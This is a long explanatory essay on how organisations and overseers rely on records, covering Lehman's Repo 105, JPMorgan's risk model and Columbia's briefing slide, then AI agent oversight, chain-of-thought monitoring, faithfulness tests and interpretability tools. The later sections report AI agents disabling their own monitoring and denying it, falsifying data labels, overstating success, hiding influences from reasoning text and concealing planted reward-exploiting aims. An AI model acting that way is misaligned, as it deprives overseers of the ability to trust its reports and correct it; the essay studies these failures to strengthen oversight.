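| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
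| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted in its working papers that a change of 0.1 in this ratio was usually material. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9.

Lehman usually got the securities back within seven to ten days. Its balance sheet measured the bank on a date everyone knew in advance, just as the pollution monitors ran on dates the EPA had published. In May 2008, one manager told a colleague that Repo 105 helped to explain why the bank's daily balance sheet was larger in the middle of the month than at the end. Another executive, Bart McDade, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on".

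Valukas found no business reason for the deals, since an ordinary repo would have raised the same cash more cheaply. Lehman could not find an American law firm to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it ran them through its London subsidiary, relying on an opinion under English law. Investors, rating agencies, regulators and Lehman's own directors did not know about the deals. Lehman even stated in the notes to its accounts that it treated repos as loans.

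Valukas left open whether Lehman had met the accounting rule. He thought this didn't matter, because a court could find the accounts seriously misleading either way. Repo 105 made outsiders think that Lehman was reducing its debts faster than it was. It did not create the property losses that helped to bring Lehman down, and the bank used it mainly for securities that were easy to sell.

### JPMorgan's new measure of risk

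Lehman's staff put loans in a different category. JPMorgan Chase's staff changed how they measured the risk of their positions without moving the positions themselves.

Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will rarely exceed over a given period. If a bank puts its one-day value at risk at $100 million with 95 per cent confidence, it expects to lose more than $100 million on about one day in 20, but the figure does not show how much more it could lose on those days.

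A bank cannot observe this number directly, so it has to make assumptions. Suppose a trader makes two bets that partly cancel out, one that gains when a market index rises and another that gains when a similar index falls. If daily changes follow a bell curve, the combined value at risk is

√(A² + B² − 2ρAB)

where A and B are the values at risk of the two bets and ρ is the correlation, which is 1 if the indices move in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. Let each bet have a value at risk of $100 million. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is also $100 million. With a correlation of 0.875, it is $50 million. A modeller who had good reason to revise the correlation could therefore halve the reported risk, and so could one who merely wanted a lower number.

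In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, were building large bets on whether companies would default on their debts. In January, these bets helped push the bank over its limit for value at risk for several days. The office's staff argued that the model used to calculate this figure overstated the risk, and at the end of the month the office adopted a new one. The office's reported value at risk dropped from $132 million to $66 million. Over the first quarter, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net amount of debt that the bets covered. It lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

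The bank's task force later found an arithmetic mistake in the new model. The modeller meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, it gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 per cent, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 per cent. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake halved every such change. The task force could not say exactly how much the mistake had lowered the value at risk. If it had halved the figure for the whole portfolio, the traders could have doubled their bets before the reported risk returned to its old level.

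In April 2012 JPMorgan told investors that the office's average value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and gave the figure as $129 million. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* reports that Douglas Braunstein, the bank's former finance chief, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the bank had reversed the "interim change" before filing its quarterly report, so it had no model change to disclose. Whether or not the law required disclosure, an investor who compared April's figure with the previous quarter's was unknowingly comparing results from two different models.

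Banks should be able to change their models, since an old model can also be wrong. A bank could publish the figures from both models for a while and check the new model against actual losses. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed a 95 per cent value at risk on about 12 or 13. But that check requires accurate daily prices, and investigators for a US Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan's traders had been valuing their positions in ways that hid losses. The banks on the other side of the trades used their own prices, and by April 2012 they were disputing JPMorgan's valuations by as much as $690 million.

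### The Columbia slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* and hit the left wing. The foam came loose 81.7 seconds after launch, according to the accident board's summary on Spaceflight Now. Engineers had about two weeks to work out whether the shuttle could land safely. *Columbia* broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

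While *Columbia* was in orbit, a team of engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing. The model was based on tests with pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers put the piece that hit the wing at 1,920 cubic inches (roughly 31 litres), or 640 times as large, so they had little basis for applying the model to it. Later analysis reduced the figure to 400 times.

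The engineers did report the two volumes, but on the last line of a briefing slide, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces. Just above, they had written that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". But they titled the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". By conservatism they meant that the model had predicted more damage to the shuttle's protective tiles than the foam caused in tests. A hurried manager could easily take the title to mean that the shuttle was safe.

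Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, analysed the slide for the accident investigation. He counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 simple sentences. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for things as different as a detectable effect in a test and damage that could kill the crew. Tufte suggested a better title would have mentioned the "irrelevance" of the models.

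The information got shorter still as it moved up. The team's briefing, already cut to 40 minutes, became a three-minute item at the meeting of senior mission managers. E-mails from worried engineers at two NASA centres never reached those managers.

A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. The slide was about tiles, but the foam had breached the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. The managers also seemed to have made up their minds. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listened to tapes of their meetings and noticed a "rush" to conclude that the foam did not threaten the flight. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. Film of the launch could not settle the question. Spaceflight Now explains that three camera sites could have filmed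 at least part of the event, but one lost track of the shuttle, another had a badly maintained lens, and the third filmed only the top of the wing.

Still, the number on the slide's last line was a good reason to get more pictures. A manager who had started with that number would have had to explain why a model based on pieces of foam a few hundred times smaller was good enough.

NASA's records had also understated the danger of foam before the flight. Its problem database included foam strikes only if officials had declared them "in-flight anomalies", so searches would have missed many others. After foam hit part of a booster rocket in October 2002, officials repeated earlier reasons for accepting such strikes and continued flights. The chair of the mission management team later called that reasoning "lousy" in an e-mail.

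### Why do organisations keep such records?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's paperwork and controls instead of its work. He was writing about the spread of audits through British hospitals, schools and universities as well as companies. Auditors cannot watch thousands of lessons or operations, so they ask whether the organisation has a system for checking them and has filled in the forms. The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever is easiest to audit. Power warned that staff might satisfy the auditors with a separate set of documents and carry on as before, or might reshape the work itself to suit the audit.

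Ernst & Young's audit of Lehman partly fits this account. The firm was comfortable with the policy under which Lehman recorded loans as sales, but would not give Valukas an opinion on whether the amounts were material. A policy that is acceptable when applied to a billion dollars can be misleading when applied to fifty billion. Yet auditors of a large bank have little choice but to rely on its controls, since it makes far more entries than they could check. Power persuasively described how auditing can become a ritual, but did not measure how often it does.

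The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued more broadly in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their rules, departments and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Such procedures may get in the way of the work, so people keep them separate from what they actually do and avoid looking too closely at whether the two match. A hospital, for instance, can report how many patients it has treated without finding out how many it cured.

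Lehman's limits on Repo 105 look much like this. Its cap at the start of 2008 was $25 billion, but Lehman used about twice that amount in each of the next two quarters. NASA required a safety review before each launch, but the official who ran it held several posts and was, in effect, supposed to independently assess his own activities. The shuttle programme also paid for much of the safety staff's work, and this has the same weakness as letting factories pay their auditors. Such gaps can let skilled people use their judgment where the official rules are clumsy or contradict one another, and Meyer and Rowan did not regard the gaps as simple dishonesty.

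The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a figure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to track. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, that paid contractors according to pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to test questions.

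A year earlier, the economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point about monetary policy. A central bank may notice that the money supply rises and falls with spending, and try to control spending by controlling money. But banks and their customers can respond by moving to other kinds of deposit and credit, and the old relationship then breaks down even if nobody falsifies a figure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

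Both banks fit this pattern well. A fall in leverage used to be a sign that a bank had become safer. Once investors demanded lower leverage, Lehman's managers set quarter-end targets, and their staff found a way to meet them that left the bank owing just as much. In February 2008, the head of one trading group wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it". JPMorgan's traders had a limit on value at risk, and a new model was an easier way to get under it than selling positions. *Columbia* fits less well, because the managers were under pressure to keep to a launch schedule but were not trying to hit a number on the slide.

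Strathern's version is too strong if taken literally. The reformed audits in Gujarat produced much more accurate readings, even though the regulator could still use them to shut down a factory. All three cases became famous because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often tidy records mislead.

### Would more records have helped?

The investigators learned what had happened largely from other records, so these cases don't show that institutions should rely less on records and more on people who know the work. Valukas had Lehman's e-mails, its accounting manual and its internal totals for Repo 105. His team's report ran to 2,200 pages and took about a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Wall Street 'Abuzz' Over Lehman Autopsy Report* (2010). The Senate investigators could compare JPMorgan's value at risk with other measures the bank kept. A risk manager had dismissed one of these,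 which indicated in March 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The investigators of the *Columbia* accident had tapes and e-mails, and they also fired foam at a panel from the front edge of a shuttle's wing, making a hole about 40 centimetres across.

These investigators had large staffs and already knew which failure they had to explain. An overseer who received the same material before the failure would have had far more to read and much less idea what to look for. NASA already had records of 5,396 shuttle hazards and of 3,233 waivers it had issued for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. Officials had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

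A few well-chosen records from independent people would probably have been more useful than a larger archive. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks whether US Air Force rockets are ready for launch. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with these checks and 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The rockets and budgets may also have differed, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to independent checking. The board recommended that NASA set up its own technical authority, with separate funding and no responsibility for the schedule.

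A bank's overseer can remove much of the advantage of a well-timed deal by asking for an average balance instead of the balance on one day. Large American banks now calculate one of their main leverage ratios partly from the daily average of their assets. Moving $50 billion off the balance sheet for ten days in a 90-day quarter would lower that average by only about $5.6 billion. To lower it by the full $50 billion, Lehman would have had to keep that amount in Repo 105 all quarter, at a higher cost than an ordinary loan.

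## Can overseers rely on an AI agent's own account of its work?

People who use AI agents often have far more to check than they can read, as do the auditors of a large bank. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it, connected to software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, perhaps by editing a file, and the model reads the result before planning the next step. An agent can repeat this many times during its user's lunch break and produce more code than the user could read in a day.

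Checking everything soon becomes impractical, even for simple work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 test answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. The obvious alternative is to read what the agent writes about its work.

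### Three records of one job

Suppose a shop asks an agent to fix a program that miscalculates refunds. The program has 48 automated tests, each of which runs part of it and compares the result with the right answer. The agent changes the code, runs the tests and says it has finished. An overseer may then have three records of the job.

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains here | What an overseer can check it against |
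|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The surrounding software, automatically | 47 tests passed, 1 skipped | The files, and a fresh run of the tests |
| Report | The agent, when it finishes | "Fixed the refund error. All tests pass." | The log |
| Reasoning text | The agent, as it works | The refund test needs a database that isn't available, so skip it | The log for what the agent did, but only experiments for why |

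Every test that ran passed, so the report is nearly true, but the test for refunds was skipped. A manager who read only the report, and not the log, might put the program back into use without knowing to ask about the missing test.

A log of an agent's actions is the best evidence of what happened, because the agent did not write it. The log must be kept where the agent cannot change it and cover everything the agent can do. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

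A complete log makes an agent's work auditable, meaning that someone could reconstruct each step, but it can be nearly useless to a busy person because several thousand lines of file names and commands are not legible. A short report is legible, but a reader can't reconstruct the steps from it. Some researchers have proposed attaching to each summary the commands and results behind it. The accountant at Umma did something similar when he noted whose seal supported each of the foreman's credits.

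An overseer needs a way to check agents' reports because they are sometimes false. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened its own safety monitoring and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, is the set of intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Developers first encouraged models to write these steps because doing so improved their answers, and only later began to use the text for oversight. That makes it more like Lehman's e-mails than the firm's published accounts. Such a by-product can reveal more than a document written for inspectors, but it may reveal less once people start judging the model by it.

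### What developers read

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Few of them watched an agent at work or read its reasoning as it appeared. They put more effort into agreeing a plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. Several treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan", one said. But a plan is written before the work starts, so it can't prove that the agent followed it.

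Many of the developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is stronger evidence, since a test runs the code. It is much weaker if the agent also wrote the tests, because the agent then produced both the code and the check on it. One developer thought people could stop reading the code altogether, but only if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.

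The agents' accounts did help. One developer had an agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were there and connected correctly. Another compared the agent's explanations with its changes and questioned any changes that seemed unnecessary. The developers found it slow to review code they had not written, and whenever an agent corrected a mistake, they had to read everything again in case the fix had altered something else. A summary that directs them to the right part of the code can save time even if they don't fully trust it.

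The overseers relied most on the agent when they knew least about the subject. One had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, but sounded confident even then.

Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how often such habits caused developers to miss mistakes. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review. People who delegate a week's work at once will presumably depend on summaries even more.

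*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it. A developer who approves code after reading only a summary may be in much the same position as the engineer whose seal was on the Hyatt Regency drawings.

### How much does reasoning text reveal?

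A model's reasoning text can help overseers answer questions that they can't answer from a log. If a model does badly on a test, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or wasn't trying, but its reasoning might show which was true.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports a test of how much difference this makes. After Astra carried out a task, a second model, called a monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. Some monitors saw only the reasoning text, some saw only the actions and final answers, and some saw everything. The researchers then compared the monitors' verdicts with the correct ones.

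They scored each monitor by a measure that combines two rates:

score = share of positive cases it detects × share of negative cases it clears

For example, a monitor that detects 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every run as cheating scores zero, because it clears no honest runs.

Monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. It often left out the evidence the monitor needed and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of equal length, much of the gap disappeared.

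In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning text gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did. An overseer who read only Astra's reasoning would have missed those mentions.

Astra writes less partly because it can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any intermediate steps. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times as long, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than Sol over what its reasoning text contained, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence.

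OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor but said it was also better behaved. Part of the evidence came from a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

The monitor in that comparison judged the models partly by their reasoning text, so fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its text revealed less. Better behaviour probably explains most of the fall. The serious cases included deleting data and uploading sensitive files, which a monitor can often spot from the actions alone, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But the figures don't show how much of the fall came from better behaviour.

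### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation of a model's behaviour is faithful if it reports what produced that behaviour. An unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible, so nobody can check faithfulness just by reading the explanation. Researchers instead change something that might influence the model and see whether the explanation mentions it.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one such test. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again with an added cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option D. If the model switches to the professor's option on 300 questions, the cue has influenced those answers. If its reasoning mentions the professor in only 90 of those 300 cases, it has left out the influence in the other 210, or 70 per cent.

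Actual results have been about this bad. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25 per cent of the time that it had used a hint, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Both models are now old. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent audits, but less of it in more powerful models.

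Hints like these catch a model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Davies and Bearman describe two other ways reasoning text can be unfaithful. A model may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words do not describe its actual calculation. Researchers can test for this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The text might also carry information that an ordinary reader would miss, in which case rewording it without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could reason this way. Since no single test covers all three problems, a good score on one test is not enough to show that the reasoning text is faithful.

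Reasoning text still has some value despite these results. Reasoning that omits a professor's opinion leaves out a small influence, as people often do. Davies and Bearman also cite a study of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, which concluded that models' explanations of themselves help predict what they will do.

A more hopeful argument is that reasoning text should be reliable on difficult tasks. If a model has to write out its steps to solve a problem, the important steps should be in the text for a monitor to read. On this view, failures to mention a hint matter less, because the model could follow the hint without writing anything down.

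*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) casts doubt on whether overseers can rely on an agent's own account of its work. It reports cases in which the model needed its reasoning text, but a monitor could not tell from that text what had influenced the model's behaviour. The researchers do not know why. They studied only harmless behaviour, so a complicated and dangerous plan might still be easier to detect. They also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by listing everything in the question as an influence, even though such a list would be unhelpful to an overseer.

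### Convincing answers that are wrong

The way developers train a model can also affect how easily its answers mislead people. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works well if they can recognise a good answer, but training also rewards answers that merely look correct if they can't tell the difference.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about long passages or its solutions to programming problems. Nobody had told the model to mislead them, but after the training they approved more of its answers even though it was no better at the tasks. Out of every 100 wrong answers, people accepted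 about 24 more than before on the reading questions and 18 more on the programming problems.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that were easier to check. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems while a smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether each solution was correct. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The rounds with wrong solutions gave the verifier practice at catching them.

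As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions became better at recognising correct ones but worse at spotting deliberately wrong ones. The prover was also somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. The method relied on problems whose answers the researchers already knew, and such answers are rarely available for the work people most want agents to do.

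Since then, developers have increasingly trained agents on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The result of such a check doesn't depend on how persuasive an answer sounds. But a model can learn to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted, and researchers have found that some agents' code repairs passed every test but did not work. Programs are also little help in checking legal advice or long-term plans, which someone with the right expertise has to judge.

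Agents still overstate their confidence or success. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged lesser misbehaviour, a category that includes such overstatement, in 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks, down from 19.5 per cent of Sol's.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a much larger improvement in a simulated research task. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. Apollo warned against being much reassured by such low rates, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

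When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them, so asking an agent about its report is not an independent check. Rare falsehoods are also hard to catch by sampling. Inspecting five of Sol's runs at random would have given an overseer nearly a nine in ten chance of finding at least one with false labels, while inspecting 100 of Astra's would have given only about a one in six chance. As agents become more honest, people may see less reason to check them and be less prepared for the false reports that remain.

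### When one model checks another

When an agent's logs are too long for people to read in full, another AI model can read every line and pass the few worrying cases to a human. OpenAI now runs such monitors on all of Astra's work that involves using tools, both inside the company and for customers.

AI reviewers also make mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, monitors sometimes failed to track whether a user had given permission before or after an agent ran some code. They also flagged Sol for cheating when its reasoning described a temporary shortcut that it had later removed. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model was not trying to deceive it. A persuasive report may therefore mislead an AI reviewer as well as a person.

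A second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If the second reviewer misses half of the faults that the first one misses, together they miss 5 per cent. If they always miss the same faults, they still miss 10 per cent, the same as one reviewer alone.

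AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

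One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when their results matched. Such agreement is some evidence that the results are correct, but weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately. It is weaker still if the second agent has read the first one's report, because an omission in the report can then mislead both.

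Overseers can get more from a second reviewer by giving it different evidence. In the refund example, a reviewer that reads "All tests pass" may just repeat it, while one that reruns the 48 tests will find that one does not run. People can also recheck a random sample of the reviewers' verdicts, including cases where the reviewer found nothing wrong. This is especially important when one company makes both the agent and its reviewer, an arrangement with some of the same weaknesses as letting factories choose and pay their auditors.

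### If people can no longer read the text

All these checks become harder if the reasoning text stops being ordinary language. Davies and Bearman cite research in which advanced models used words in ways unnatural to human readers. When OpenAI published some agents' reasoning in a recent incident report, it added plain-language versions, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. Reid and colleagues list a similar danger for groups of agents, whose messages to one another may drift into a form people cannot follow.

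Shorthand in an AI agent's notes is not suspicious in itself, since people who work together also abbreviate. But if an overseer needs an AI model to translate the notes, the translation is another account that someone has to check. Spanish officials had a similar problem when they had to ask a khipu's keeper what the khipu recorded.

A model might also do more of its reasoning without writing any text. Researchers have built experimental models that reason largely through internal calculations, and companies have an incentive to use such designs if they turn out to be faster or more capable. Davies and Bearman know of no company that has confirmed that a leading model works this way. Press reports have suggested that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

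Davies and Bearman want AI companies to publish regular measurements, so that outsiders can notice a decline before it causes a failure. One measurement would score the readability of a model's reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). An AI model would assign the scores, after researchers had compared its judgments with people's. Companies would also publish the results of several faithfulness tests, the share of harmful behaviour that their monitors miss, and how much access to the reasoning improves the monitors' performance.

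Each of these measurements has appeared in at least one report from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but none of the three companies publishes all of them. The companies use different tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare their results. They would also have to publish any readability score alongside the other results, because a clear explanation can be false.

To verify these figures, outsiders would need access to the original reasoning text and some details of how the model works. Companies have reasons to refuse, since competitors could train their own models on the text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose limiting access to governments, accredited researchers and other approved evaluators. Some developers have already shared such text with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

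Publishing the figures might not be enough to stop the decline. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor the same day it released the model, so outsiders could scrutinise the decision to release it only afterwards. A company can at least avoid making the problem worse by not penalising a model in training for writing about misbehaviour, since the model may learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, and it is still investigating why the model gained so much control over what it writes. The company is also looking into ways to monitor a model's internal activity, which would not depend on the model's own words.

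## Can AI put the inside of a model into words that people can check?

A language model's internal activity is a fuller record of its work than anything it writes. Developers can save all of it, but nobody can tell what the model was doing by reading it directly. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, then recalculates the list in a series of steps called layers. These numbers are called activations. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, has about 4,000 of them per token at each of its 36 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces roughly 150 million.

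Overseers need a translation of a model's activations because its actions alone often don't reveal its reasons. For example, a model that declines to blackmail an engineer in a safety test may avoid blackmail in general, or may have declined because it recognised the test. Its activations may differ between the two cases, but an overseer would need the difference put into words.

Most of these numbers mean little individually, because each one contributes to many patterns. A feature is a pattern across many activations that seems to stand for something, such as Texas or an apology. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a large collection:

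activation ≈ 2.1 × pattern 507 + 0.8 × pattern 12,044 + …

A feature is active when its pattern is one of the few in use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the patterns have no names. Someone has to work out what, if anything, each one means.

### Describing a feature

A large model can have millions of features, far too many for people to label. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used one language model to describe individual neurons in an older one, GPT-2. Others have since adapted the method to features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) sets out the usual steps. Researchers collect passages on which a feature fires and ask a model to describe what they have in common. They then give another model the description and some new passages, and ask it to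 predict where the feature will fire.

In a recent version, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the first model up to ten passages on which the feature fired most strongly and up to twenty covering the range from weak to strong. The model then wrote a one-sentence description. The test used up to 50 new passages on which the feature fired and 50 on which it did not. Qwen and Mistral models, which come from different companies, tested each other's descriptions.

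Suppose a test like this uses 100 passages of each kind.

| | Description fits | Description doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 20 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 20 | 80 |

The description fits 80 per cent of the passages on which the feature fires. It fits 100 passages in all, and the feature fires on 80 of them.

The 20 passages that the description "apologies" missed might be unrelated, in which case the description is probably about as good as one sentence can be. But they might all show someone concealing a mistake, which an overseer would very much want to know. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the passages to find out.

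The other 20 errors, where the description fits but the feature doesn't fire, are more serious than they look. Suppose the feature fires on only one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. In 100,000 passages, it would fire on 100, and the description would fit 80 of those. If the description still wrongly fitted a fifth of the remaining passages, that would add 19,980, and the feature would fire on only 0.4 per cent of the passages that fit the description.

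### Descriptions that are too broad

Automated descriptions tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the researchers' collection of text, a model may describe the feature as the name "Tom". That description will get a perfect score because the test passages come from the same collection. When the researchers checked features against exact text patterns, about half had almost perfect descriptions and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

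One remedy is to have a model write new passages from the description and see whether the feature fires. A passage with "Tom" but no "Hello" would expose the mistake. Another remedy is to test the description on harder passages, where a similar feature fires but this one does not.

A description can also be accurate but fit many features equally well. In one set of labels that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined, 101 features shared the description "plural nouns". The features presumably do different things, but an overseer can't tell from the labels how they differ.

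Even a high score does not show that a feature affects what the model does. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) cites research in which features from networks with random weights scored nearly as well as features from trained ones. An untrained network can still respond consistently to a particular word, and another model can describe that response correctly.

### Asking a second model

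A newer approach is to train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copied activations from one model into the early layers of another and added a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They had trained the second model, the activation oracle, on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the first model's instructions, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the passage the activations came from.

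An oracle is much easier to use than a list of features, but the question it is asked may suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026 by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a method that needs no question. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward in training when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

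They scored the match as

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text contained much, but not all, of the information in the activations.

### Planting a fact and looking for it

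Researchers don't usually know what an activation represents, so they can't easily check whether a description of it is correct. One solution is to plant a fact or a goal in a model and see whether the method used to produce descriptions recovers it.

| What researchers planted | Method | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | Activation oracle | 21% | 4% with the best earlier tool for reading activations |
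| A coded instruction that the model follows but doesn't reveal | Activation oracle | 59% | 52% with the best earlier tool |
| Details about invented people | Activation oracle | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 | About 5% for untrained open models |
| A hidden aim | Natural language autoencoder | 12–15% of audits | Under 3% with other tools |

The first three results come from Karvonen and colleagues. The secrets did not appear in the text the models were reading, so the oracle could not have copied them from there. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, the oracle did worse than a method that needed no access to activations, such as getting the model to complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

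To give a model a more elaborate hidden aim, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an imaginary Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in the systems that score AI models' answers. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal this. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was using what it had learned about the flaws to exploit them, and not just that it favored chocolate.

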